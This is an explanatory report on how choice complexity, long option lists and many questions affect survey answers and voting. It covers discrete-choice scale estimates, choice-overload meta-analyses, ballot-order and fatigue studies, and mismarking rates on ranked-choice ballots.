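In the courier study, θ₁ was −0.806 and θ₂ was 0.612. The scale starts at 1 when the choice is obvious and falls to 0.77 at an entropy of 0.66, where the errors have about 70% more variance than for an obvious choice. It then rises, passing 1 at an entropy of about 1.32, and would reach 3.3 if all nine couriers were equally attractive. So according to the model, people answered least consistently on fairly easy choices and most consistently on the hardest ones.

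Choices did not simply get noisier as complexity rose in any of the eight data sets. Of the two other data sets, the one on canoeing sites comes closest to that pattern. Its estimates imply that scale falls across the observed range, but the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because the entropy of the choices only ran from 1.04 to 1.32. The other, on bundles of orange juice, covered almost the whole possible range and still showed no significant effect.

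### Why consistency recovers

One of Swait and Adamowicz's two explanations for the recovery is that people try harder when a choice looks difficult. They take this idea from the marketing researchers Keller and Staelin, who thought that people put in more effort up to a point and then become less effective. That could explain the four data sets in which consistency only rose, if none of them reached that point. But it predicts that consistency will rise and then fall, and in the other four data sets it fell and then rose.

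Their other explanation is that options with very high entropy are nearly equal in value, so people have little to disagree about. This is plausible when the options are alike in every respect. If two playgrounds are the same distance away and have similar equipment, a resident who misjudges how much she cares about distance will misjudge both by the same amount. But entropy is just as high when one playground is close but badly equipped and the other is distant but excellent, if their advantages balance. High entropy can therefore mean either that the choice hardly matters or that it involves a painful trade-off.

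A high scale also doesn't mean that people choose well. Suppose one of nine couriers has a value 5 units above the other eight. Entropy is then 0.31, the courier model gives a scale of 0.83, and people choose the best courier 89% of the time. If its lead is only half a unit, entropy is 2.18 and the scale is almost four times higher, at 3.17, but people choose the best courier only 38% of the time. This is because the scale describes how strongly people respond to a given difference in value, and the difference in the second case is only a tenth as large.

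The recovery may even be partly an artefact. In a choice between two options, entropy depends only on the difference in value. Letting the scale vary with entropy is then just a way of bending the curve that connects differences in value to choices. If people notice small differences more reliably than an ordinary logit model assumes, the fitted scale will be high for close choices, even if complexity does nothing. The data sets all had at least three options, which helps a little, but each survey kept the number of options fixed. Within a survey, entropy therefore varied because the options were closer together or further apart, and nobody saw a longer or shorter table. (*Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* makes the related point that researchers usually assume such measures reflect how difficult a choice feels, because they can't observe the difficulty itself.)

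Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge other problems. They assumed that everyone had the same tastes, so some of what looks like a change in scale could be disagreement between people. They also assumed that people weigh all the attributes instead of switching to simpler rules.

Swait and Adamowicz's results are good evidence that the scale isn't constant. Treating it as constant can bias the estimated weights and make them less precise. The results are much weaker evidence that complexity degrades answers. Swait and Adamowicz concluded that questions give less noisy information above some threshold of complexity, though they advised researchers to keep some easier questions to separate noise from taste.

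### Making the table longer

Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, tested the effect of complexity more directly, using choices about travel times and costs. They varied the number of options, attributes, levels per attribute and questions, as well as the range of the levels. All five affected the scale, but none had a systematic effect on willingness to pay, as one would expect if complexity mainly adds noise without changing how people trade time against money. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, list DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, among the studies that connect harder tasks with less consistent choices.

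Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about size. They had 909 Dutch yogurt buyers make 16 choices each. The first eight were the same for everyone, with two yogurts, seven attributes and the option of buying neither. For the other eight, Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups, some of which saw only three attributes or as many as six yogurts. They measured each question's size by counting the mental steps needed to find the best yogurt, which ranged from 17 to 125. They scored accuracy from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), much as Payne and colleagues had.

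The number of steps had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was lower when the yogurts were close in overall value, when each had both strong and weak points, and when their strengths lay in different attributes. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people can see that a table is large and respond by trying harder, but don't adjust enough when the trade-offs in it are difficult.

The finding about closeness is less informative than it looks because the accuracy measure is always low for close options, however hard people try. Nobody knew which yogurt each person liked best, so Conlon and colleagues calculated accuracy from the logit model. With two options, their score is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of choosing the better one. At a scale of 1, the score is 0.46 when the options are one unit apart and 0.05 when they are a tenth of a unit apart.

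Question size may still have had an effect. Given the statistical uncertainty, accuracy could have dropped by roughly 0.1 between the smallest and largest questions. Conlon and colleagues also repeated the analysis for 500 simulated consumers with varied tastes. For about 41% of them, more steps significantly reduced the chance of choosing the best yogurt.

The count of steps also combines two changes that seem to have worked in opposite directions. Averaging their published scale estimates gives 1.08 for the control group, which saw two yogurts with seven attributes, and 1.53 for the group that saw two yogurts with three attributes. That suggests that extra attributes did make people noisier. But the scale was also higher, at 1.58 and 1.45, for the groups that saw four and six yogurts with seven attributes. A single count of steps would miss both effects. (Taste may account for part of the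 first difference, since people may care more about price when they have less else to consider.)

### Thirty-five irrelevant facts

Researchers can't avoid the problem by keeping every table short. If a survey gives a candidate's party but not their position on same-sex marriage, voters may guess the position from the party. Party then appears more important than it would if voters knew both. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, call this masking. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) also mentions the argument that very simple designs can leave out things that matter to the decision.

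Masking also makes it difficult to test the effect of length. If the apparent importance of party falls when a researcher adds attributes, people may be paying less attention, or they may no longer need party to guess at other things. Bansak and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. First, they showed people a candidate's party, age and positions on same-sex marriage and health care, and asked them to guess other facts, such as the name of the candidate's elementary school. They kept as fillers the facts that people didn't associate with any of the four core attributes. In the second stage, they added different numbers of these fillers to the table and asked people to choose between two candidates for the US Senate. After finding that five fillers had little effect, they went up to 35, including some they had not tested in the first stage.

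With no fillers, sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 percentage points, and the effect never fell below 14.7 points as fillers were added. In a second panel, whose members took fewer surveys, the effect of sharing the voter's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points with no fillers to 12.2 with 35. Bansak and colleagues describe these declines as modest, and finding four relevant facts among 39 is impressive. But detecting an effect of 14.7 points as reliably as one of 19.8 takes about 1.8 times as many answers, so the decline still matters for anyone with a small sample.

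They also ran a study of hotel rooms in which the fillers were things guests might care about, such as pillow material.

| Effect on the chance of choosing a room | No fillers | 18 fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | +17.5 points | +8.2 points |
| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | +9.8 points | +3.7 points |
| Paid fast internet instead of free standard internet | −30.3 points | −13.1 points |

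The effects fell by more than half, although with six fillers they all kept at least two-thirds of their size. They shrank at a similar rate, so the order of importance stayed the same.

Bansak and colleagues attribute these declines to satisficing, but some decline would happen even if people read everything. Suppose an ocean view is worth one unit to a guest choosing between two otherwise identical rooms. At a scale of 1, the view raises the chance that she chooses a room from 50% to 73%, or by 23 points. Now add a filler attribute worth three units to her. The rooms match on it half the time, and otherwise each is equally likely to have the advantage. When the rooms differ on the filler, it usually determines her choice. The average effect of the view therefore falls to 14 points, even though she pays full attention to both attributes and values the view as much as before.

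Respondents' separate ratings of each room showed a similar decline. Bansak and colleagues take this as evidence against a related explanation, that choices were already too lopsided for the room's view to change them. But the ratings don't settle the question, because respondents may also rate a room by comparing it with the others they have seen. The candidate study is the cleaner test, because most of its fillers probably had no effect on the choice and so couldn't crowd out other attributes. If so, the true effect of satisficing is probably closer to the smaller declines in that study than to the larger ones in the hotel study.

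Real surveys rarely come near these limits. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, found a median of five attributes and a maximum of seven. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, another review, found a maximum of ten. But Bansak and colleagues used volunteers from online panels, many of them experienced at surveys, and people who rarely take surveys might give up sooner. Choosing a senator is also a more familiar task than choosing between cancer treatments.

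### What people leave out

Eye-tracking is a more direct way to find out what people ignore. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, recorded the eye movements of 32 people in Melbourne as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither, for insomnia or joint pain. Each person answered eight questions with three to eight attributes. Half started with the short questions and half with the long ones, so practice and tiredness shouldn't explain differences between the two.

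Everyone looked at every attribute for at least one of the medicines on the first three-attribute question, but only half did on the last eight-attribute question. Some of that drop occurred because a longer list gives people more chances to miss something. People missed about 2% of the attributes on the shortest questions and 11% on the longest, which is only about one of the eight attributes on average. The layout may be partly to blame, because attention dropped most sharply when Spinks and Mortimer introduced realistic product labels, which added a lot of text at once.

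On one question, 22% of people never looked at the price, which would distort any estimate of willingness to pay. Only 10 of the 32 people looked at the same share of attributes in every question. These results suggest that most people do not ignore the same attributes throughout, although analysts sometimes assume they do. The sample was small and unusually well educated, so Spinks and Mortimer expect the general population to miss more attributes.

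People can look at an attribute without using it in their choice. *Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance* (2018) used a statistical model to estimate that, on average, two of the five attributes in a standard survey affected people's choices. That is far fewer than the eye-tracking results suggested. The surveys were different, but there are other reasons to expect a gap. Someone may read about side effects and decide that they don't matter to her. The model may also have classified attributes with very small weights as completely ignored, as Banavar and Bansak's model did in simulations.

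### Making the same question easier

Jonker and colleagues tested two ways to make questions easier without dropping any attributes. They asked 3,320 Dutch adults to repeatedly choose the better of two health states. Each state was described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with five levels of severity for each. In some versions, the two states had the same level on three of the five attributes, so people only had to compare the other two. Jonker and colleagues call this overlap. They also tried colour, either shading worse levels in darker purple or highlighting the attributes that differed.

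| Version | Relative consistency (scale) | Gave up during the choices |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| No overlap, purple shading | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Overlap, no colour | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Overlap and highlighting | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Overlap and purple shading | 1.25 | 7.3% |

Overlap raised consistency by 33%, and adding colour brought the gain to between 64% and 67%. Colour alone had no effect on consistency, but fewer people gave up. People without overlap were also noisier than average on their first three choices, while those with overlap were not. Those who quit tended to be older and somewhat less educated, so the easier versions kept more of the people surveys often lose. If those people were also less consistent, the true benefit of overlap may be slightly larger than the table shows.

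People also used more attributes. *Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance*, which describes a trial with the same kinds of versions, estimated that the number rose from two to three with either overlap or colour coding, and to four with both. Overlap probably works partly by making shortcuts less useful, as ties between profiles did in Banavar and Bansak's experiments.

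The drawback is that each question now compares only two of the five attributes, so each attribute is compared in 40% of the questions instead of all of them. As a rough guide, when the options are fairly close, the information in each answer rises with the square of the scale. Overlap alone would then provide about 0.7 times as much information about each attribute as the original survey, and overlap with purple shading about 1.1 times as much. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three matching attributes are more than necessary, but they didn't test fewer.

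The new versions also changed the apparent preferences. Overlap made people focus less on the first and last attributes in the list, which usually get the most attention. Highlighting led them to give more weight to severe problems and less to moderate ones. Purple shading widened the gap between "slight" and "moderate" problems, two terms that Dutch speakers find hard to tell apart. Jonker and colleagues regard most of these changes as improvements, and their main results held when they allowed preferences to differ between versions.

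The extra consistency may not all reflect better answers. A person could answer very consistently by always choosing the description with less dark purple, without thinking about what living with either condition would be like. Overlap doesn't give people such an obvious cue, so the 33% gain from overlap alone is easier to trust.

### Can stable averages hide individual shortcuts?

In Bansak and colleagues' most reassuring result, the relative importance of the attributes hardly changed as the tables grew. That result is an average, though, so individuals could still have changed how they decided.

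Suppose two candidates always differ on party, same-sex marriage and health care, and each voter agrees with exactly one of them on each. In one town, a third of the voters look only at party, a third only at same-sex marriage and a third only at health care. In another, every voter considers all three and prefers the candidate they agree with on more of them, but picks the other one by mistake one time in six.

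| Attributes on which the candidate wins | Share of votes, one attribute per voter | Share of votes, all three with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 100% | 83% |
| Two | 67% | 83% |
| One | 33% | 17% |
| None | 0% | 17% |

In both towns, a candidate who wins on party gets 67% of the votes on average, and the same is true of the other two attributes, so a standard analysis of average effects would find no difference between the towns. If half of the careful voters in the second town grew tired and each looked at only one attribute, with equal numbers choosing each attribute, the averages would not change.

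So people could be taking many more shortcuts in the longer tables without changing the order of importance that Bansak and colleagues measured. They may already take shortcuts in short tables, since take-the-best was the most common strategy in Banavar and Bansak's experiments with only six attributes. A city can rely on the averages to learn whether residents care more about distance or cost, but not to predict support for a particular playground, because a candidate or project with two advantages out of three would get 67% of the vote in one town and 83% in the other.

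To tell the towns apart, a researcher has to look at particular combinations of attributes or at each person's choices over many questions. Even then, it is easy to confuse noise with taste. Swait and Adamowicz describe research on three groups of customers who appeared to have completely different preferences. Once the analysts allowed the amount of noise to differ between groups, they found that the groups shared some of their tastes.

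## Do more options and more questions make choices worse?

A city can make a ballot longer by listing more options under one question or by asking more questions. Researchers call the harm from too many options choice overload and the harm from too many questions choice fatigue. Either can occur without the other. A voter might give up on a single question that lists forty projects. Yes-or-no questions have only two options each, but a voter may have stopped reading them carefully by the thirtieth.

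### Six jams or twenty-four

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them used the coupon, compared with 30% of those who saw six jams. Self-selection explains little of this difference. Shoppers chose whether to stop, so the larger display may have drawn more casual browsers, but these extra browsers would have had to outnumber everyone else at the table by nine to one to account for the gap.

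In another of their experiments, 67 people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who had 30 options enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those who had 6 options. At the end, 12% of the group with 30 options accepted a box of chocolates in place of money, compared with 48% of the group with 6.

These results are surprising because extra options can't harm someone who can ignore them without effort. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) describes one way they could cause harm. If people shorten a long list before examining the options, they may discard the ones that differ most from the rest and end up considering a narrower range than a short list would have offered.

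Later studies often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the long-list and short-list groups divided by the standard deviation, with positive values indicating overload. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), compared with 0.77 for the jam study. Scheibehenne had repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as the original, and found almost no effect.

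The results varied much more than they would by chance alone. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12 (a standard deviation of 0.35). If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.66 and 0.70, so a longer list could do considerable harm or considerable good, depending on the setting. When the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and most of the excess variation disappeared, but removing the extremes from any set of results makes the rest look more alike.

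Published experiments reported effects 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, and the effects shrank over the years. Both patterns suggest that journals favored surprising results. The number of options on the long list made no clear difference to the effect.

### What an average of zero can hide

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010), in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*, objected that because overload has several causes, an average over all conditions is not very informative. Three of Chernev's experiments, mostly with chocolates, illustrate this. The effects were 0.72, 0.57 and 0.47 among people with no clear idea of what they wanted, and −0.36, −0.33 and −0.28 among people with a clear idea. The average of the six is 0.13, which is far from the effects in either group.

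In their *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* (2011), Scheibehenne and colleagues pointed out that people had no strong prior preferences in 58 of the 63 conditions, so the near-zero average effect could not be the result of two large groups of conditions cancelling out. When they dropped the other five conditions and those that put people under time pressure, the average was still only 0.04. They concluded that longer lists help people who have clear preferences but do not reliably harm those who lack them.

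That answers the objection about preferences fairly well, but modest overload remains possible. When Scheibehenne and colleagues also excluded their own experiments, the remaining 37 conditions averaged 0.14. The confidence interval included zero, but because it was centred on 0.14, it also included 0.28.

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev and colleagues analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely. The last column of the table gives an equivalent of each condition for a vote on city projects.

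| Condition | When overload is more likely | On a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the options | No option is clearly best | Every project has some serious drawback |
| Difficulty of the task | People have little time | A queue is forming behind the voter |
| Uncertain preferences | The options are unfamiliar | The voter has never heard of most projects |
| Goal | People want to minimise effort | The voter mainly wants to get the ballot done |

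Each condition had a significant effect, and so did the length of the list once the analysis accounted for all four. This contradicts the earlier average less directly than it seems to, because the "overall" effect in this kind of analysis depends on the mix of conditions researchers use to calculate it, and a different mix could give zero.

*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak, then falls at the same rate. Nearly all the experiments compared just two list lengths, such as 6 and 24. If the peak is at 10 options, people are more satisfied with 6 than with 24, and the experiment shows overload. If the peak is at 20, they are more satisfied with 24. If it is at 15, they are equally satisfied with both, and the experiment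 shows no effect. Familiarity with the options could easily move the peak from 10 to 20. Zhang and Xu argue that only a curve like this with a shifting peak could have produced the conflicting results, and therefore that overload is real.

Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for a curve and found that it explained only 2% of the variation. But they fitted one curve to all the studies, which would fail if each study had its own peak. A more serious problem is that the theory is compatible with any result if the peak can be anywhere. To help someone design a ballot, it has to predict where the peak will be, and so far it only predicts which way certain conditions will move it.

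Results from newer experiments still conflict. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) had more than 2,200 people decide how much of £2.50 to give to British charities. A longer list of charities improved the donations and the donors' experience. In a large field experiment with online shoppers, described in UCLA Anderson Review, showing two items worked best for turning interested visitors into buyers. People may be more likely to have a favourite cause than a favourite version of a product, which would fit the finding about prior preferences.

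*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to pilot data with 25 options. If everyone has a fixed order of preference, a longer list should never increase the share of people who choose the default, because anyone who prefers something on the short list to the default can still choose it from the long list. The data were compatible with fixed preferences (p = 0.143 using all choices and 0.120 using only the default), so there was no clear sign of overload, though a pilot might be too small to reveal a moderate amount.

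In one of Scheibehenne and colleagues' charity experiments, long lists caused overload (0.39) when people knew they would have to justify their choice. This should matter less in voting, because people don't have to justify their choice in a secret ballot.

### Long lists of candidates

Voters also face long lists of options, but they can't keep their money instead of choosing. *Choice Overload in Crowded Primary Elections* reports a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans in which large fields of candidates made people feel overwhelmed, spend less time looking at the candidates' profiles and choose more often from the first half of the ballot. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, large fields also made people less likely to abstain. Cunow, Desposato and colleagues (2021), in *Less is more*, likewise found that people learned less about the candidates when there were many of them. More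 people may therefore vote when the field is crowded, while knowing less about the candidates they choose.

Abstention could still rise in real elections. The experiment gave people a profile of every candidate, while voters have to find the information themselves, which takes more work when there are more candidates. PsyPost's *Too many choices at the ballot box* reports on Goidel's 2024 study, *More Candidates and Fewer Voters*. Goidel notes that fewer people in Louisiana left contests blank in 2020, when absentee voting was at a record high. He thinks having time and internet access at home probably makes voting less burdensome, but he can't show that this was the cause.

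Voters' tendency to favor candidates in the first half of the list is easier to test, because California orders candidates by lottery. For each election date, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and list the candidates in that order. They hold the draw after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can choose when to run based on the result. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) uses this lottery to study 23,000 local contests with over 85,000 candidates from 1996 to 2023.

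Being listed first gave candidates an average advantage of 1.51 percentage points of the vote. The advantage was close to zero for mayors and as high as 4 points for obscure offices such as school superintendent. An average advantage of 4 points would arise if 4% of voters ticked the first name and everyone else ignored the order, so even in these contests the great majority of voters don't seem to vote by position.

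When three or four candidates were listed, only the first gained from their position. In contests with five or more, the last also gained, by about half as much as the first. This is one of the clearer signs that a longer list makes voters rely more on position, although contests with many candidates may also differ in other ways.

The first-place bonus was about three times as large for incumbents as for other candidates. It was also larger for candidates whose job seemed relevant, such as teachers running for a school board. Firoozi and Carney infer that many voters go down the list and stop at the first name that looks qualified. Simon described the same rule for his house seller. It works better than always picking the first name, because a job title gives voters some information about a candidate.

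One draw sets the order for every contest on the same day, so there were far fewer independent draws than contests. Firoozi and Carney calculated their uncertainty as if the contests were independent, so their estimates may look more precise than they are. Other studies have found similar effects. In New York's 1998 Democratic primary, the order of names rotated from precinct to precinct. Koppell and Steen found that in 71 of 79 contests, candidates did best when listed first, and in seven of those the advantage was larger than the winner's margin. Party labels can't help voters choose within a primary, which may be why position mattered so often. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) covers California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002, and a later review lists it among the studies that found small or no effects.

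Rotation has an advantage over a lottery here because it shares the bonus among the candidates. A lottery stops anyone from planning to be first, but it still gives one candidate the whole bonus.

Long lists also cause plain mistakes. In California's 2003 election to recall the governor, Shue (2009) found that minor candidates received almost twice the share of the vote where their names were next to a major candidate's. Many of those votes were presumably meant for the major candidate. The gains were larger in precincts with more poor or poorly educated voters, so major candidates with more supporters there lost more votes.

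### The same proposition, further down the ballot

Measuring fatigue is harder, because contests at the bottom of a ballot usually differ from those at the top. People who skip the race for water board may be tired, or may not care about the water board. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, avoided this problem by using precinct results from San Diego County for 1992 to 2002.

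Ballots there listed the federal, state and local candidates first and the state propositions afterwards. Everyone voted on the same propositions, but the number of candidate races varied with the districts a precinct belonged to. If one neighbourhood was electing a state senator and the next was not, the same proposition was one place lower in the first. Whether a neighbourhood elects a senator that year should have nothing to do with what its residents think of, say, a bond for schools. Differences in the vote that follow the position are therefore probably due to the extra decisions. (A fiercely contested local race might bring different people to the polls, but most races that far down the ballot probably don't.)

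Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate on the list. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8% in relative terms (for example, from 10% of voters to 9.2%), and 6% of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

Each place further down the ballot lowers a proposition's support by only about 0.12 percentage points. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, a dissertation based on the same kind of natural experiment, reports a similar effect, with 1.3 points more "no" votes and 0.7 points more blanks for a proposition ten places lower. But a proposition twenty places lower would lose about 2.4 points, enough to defeat one that would otherwise have got 52%.

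Matsusaka (2016, *Public Choice*) found no advantage for propositions at the top of the ballot. Texas has assigned their order by lottery since 1986, and the correlation between position and support across 240 propositions was −0.01. In California, which doesn't use a lottery, support falls by about half a point with each place down the ballot. But California's rules long put citizens' initiatives, which pass 37% of the time, below the legislature's proposals, which pass 72% of the time. To separate popularity from position, Matsusaka controlled for support in earlier opinion polls, whose questions were not tied to the ballot order, and found no robust effect of position across 242 propositions.

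The two studies appear to conflict, but they examined different changes in ballot position. In San Diego, the whole block of propositions moved down the ballot because voters had more candidates to choose first. In Texas, the propositions changed places within the block, usually in odd-numbered years with no major candidate races on the ballot, so voters weren't already tired when they reached the propositions.

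The Texas data also couldn't have revealed an effect as small as San Diego's. A correlation from 240 propositions has a margin of error of about ±0.13. If the standard deviation is 12 points for support and 5 places for position (plausible but illustrative figures), a loss of 0.12 points per place would produce a correlation of −0.05, well within that margin. The Texas data therefore rule out a large advantage for the top of the list, but not the small drop in support with each additional decision that the San Diego data suggest.

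In 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, had the law changed so that his tax proposal would come first of eleven. Even if San Diego's figure applied within the list, moving from last to first would have gained it only about 1.2 points.

Matsusaka did find lower support for every proposition when there were more of them on the ballot. This evidence is weaker, because a crowded ballot may contain worse proposals. But it would fit with the lack of an order effect, since a voter who sees dozens of propositions might decide at once to vote "no" on everything she hasn't heard of, wherever it appears. Californians faced 48 propositions in 1914. Some states now limit the number. Arkansas and Illinois, for example, allow at most three constitutional amendments from the legislature at a time.

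### Thirty questions in a row

Survey designers also worry about fatigue. In a choice experiment, seven features with two levels each make 128 combinations. In *Discrete choice experiments*, Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025) give fatigue as one reason not to show them all to one person. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak found in 2009 that people answered the same questions faster and more uniformly when those questions came later in a questionnaire.

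Bansak and colleagues, who had tested tables with up to 35 irrelevant facts, ran a companion study on the number of questions. They asked 4,921 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between two presidential candidates 30 times. Each person saw between 4 and 20 attributes, always including party and education. If people stopped paying attention, those two attributes should have predicted their choices less well.

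| | First question | Second question | Thirtieth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of party | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Effect of education | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Variation in choices that the two explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first question and the second, which is too early for fatigue. The drop over the next 28 questions was small enough to be due to chance. People may have given the first question special care, or they may have relied on party and education until they got used to the table and began to use the other attributes. The averages don't show which explanation is right. A second sample of 1,613 people from a different panel, who had less experience with surveys, gave similar results.

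Answer quality can also look steady because people get better at a task with practice but also get bored with it, and the two effects cancel out. Jonker and colleagues' health survey showed signs that people improved with practice, and in Swait and Adamowicz's survey people drifted towards simpler rules for choosing. Banavar and Bansak found no clear fatigue even over 90 choices. Overall, learning seems to show up in the first few questions, at least when the task is hard, while serious fatigue is difficult to find at the survey lengths researchers have tried.

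For a researcher, later questions are well worth asking. Measured by squared effects, the thirtieth answer was 57% as informative as the first about education and 78% as informative about party. Thirty answers from one person are still less useful than one answer each from thirty people, because a researcher can learn little from them about how tastes vary between people.

A city shouldn't assume that its residents would cope with thirty ballot questions as well as Bansak and colleagues' participants coped with theirs. Those participants were paid, and almost none of them left before the end. They also answered the same kind of question thirty times, with the attributes in the same order each time, so they only had to learn how to read the table once. A voter who goes from judges to a bond issue to a constitutional amendment has to work out a different kind of question each time.

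The survey also could not record the behaviour that increased in San Diego. Participants had to pick one of two candidates, and neither represented the status quo, so a tired person could not abstain or vote "no", only choose carelessly. Voters can leave any question blank without penalty, and those who do are probably not a random sample of the public. But voters who fill in their ballots at home can also stop after ten questions and do the rest the next day, which people doing paid tasks have little reason to do.

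## What happens when voters are asked to rank candidates?

Ranked-choice elections are the largest test so far of whether ordinary voters can handle a ballot that asks for more than a single choice. Maine, Alaska, San Francisco and New York City all use them for some offices. Unlike paid survey participants, voters in these elections can lose their vote if they mark the ballot carelessly.

Most American ranked-choice elections use instant-runoff counting. Officials count everyone's first choices, and a candidate with more than half wins. If nobody has that many, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and move each of that candidate's ballots to its next choice. They repeat this until someone has more than half of the remaining votes. A voter's second choice matters only after her first choice is eliminated, which is why NYC Votes assures New Yorkers in *How to fill out your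 Ranked Choice ballot* that ranking others won't harm their favourite.

### What counts as a mistake

New York's ballot is a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each of five rankings. The voter fills in one oval per column, for as many columns as she likes. The table shows what can happen to her ballot.

| Term | What happens | Usual effect in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overvote | She marks two candidates in the same column | That ranking and all later ones stop counting |
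| Skipped ranking | She leaves a column blank and marks a later one | Her later choices move up |
| Repeated ranking | She marks one candidate in several columns | Only the highest mark counts |
| Short ranking | She ranks fewer candidates than she could | None, unless all her choices go out |
| Exhausted ballot | All the candidates she ranked have gone out | She has no say in the remaining rounds |

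An overvote in the first column usually voids a voter's whole vote, while one in the fourth column matters only if her first three choices are eliminated. Voters in the United States may rank only some of the candidates, but most Australian contests require them to rank everyone.

The rules for skipped rankings vary, however. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) notes that a few election offices disregard everything after two skipped rankings. Suppose a voter ranks A first and B fourth and leaves the columns between them blank. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), officials in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, count B as her second choice, while Alaska's officials ignore B. *Counting by the Book* (2026) found that Alaska's regulation requires officials to disregard repeated marks but doesn't specify whether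 the columns containing them then count as blank. If a voter marks A in the first three columns and B in the fourth, B is ignored if the repeated columns count as blank and is her second choice if they don't.

A ballot that officials accept can still work against the voter. In *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, Parry and Kidd imagine a voter who ranks only three of five candidates, putting B first, D second and A fifth. She may have put A last because she likes A least, but the count treats A as her third choice. Parry and Kidd call this a slight difference from her intent. But if the race comes down to A and C, her ballot helps A win, and error rates would not include this problem.

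### Three million ballots

*Overvotes, Overranks, and Skips* (2025), by Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley, is the largest count of these mistakes. It uses 3 million ballot records from places that are home to over three-quarters of the Americans who live under ranked-choice voting, according to the abstract in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*. In a typical ranked race, 4.8% of voters mismarked their ballot in at least one way. Far fewer lost their vote. Officials rejected 0.35% of ballots in the first round of counting and 0.53% by the last, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* (2024), an article on the paper's 2023 version.

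The breakdown, which Parry and Kidd take from the same study, shows why the two figures are so far apart.

| Mark | Share of all ballots | Share of these that officials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ranking | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Skipped ranking | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Overvote | 0.6% | 65.8% |
| Any of the three | 4.8% | 9.8% |

Overvotes appear on only about an eighth of the mismarked ballots, but Parry and Kidd calculate that about 84% of the rejected ballots had an overvote. Many of the other marks may not be mistakes. Someone who gives one candidate all five rankings may want to show strong support. Pettigrew and Radley accept this explanation for repeated rankings but treat skipped rankings as a sign of confusion. Parry and Kidd reasonably ask why the two are treated differently, since neither gives the voter any advantage.

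More seriously, officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote in a ranked race as in an unranked one, which implies a rejection rate of about 0.05% in unranked races. Brian Cannon of FairVote Action, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, said it was unfair to compare overvotes in later rounds with those in a single-choice election. A ranked ballot does give voters more chances to overvote, since someone with five columns to fill in can overvote in each.

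The extra chances don't seem to fully explain the difference. If voters had a 0.05% risk of overvoting in each column, about 0.25% of five-column ballots would contain an overvote, less than half of the 0.6% in the table. Pettigrew and Radley also compared unranked votes with first choices alone, since both require the voter to pick only one candidate. Pettigrew told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that officials were still five to ten times as likely to reject the ranked ballot. Cannon's objection therefore explains much of the mismarking but not the gap in first-round rejections, which is roughly three ballots in a thousand.

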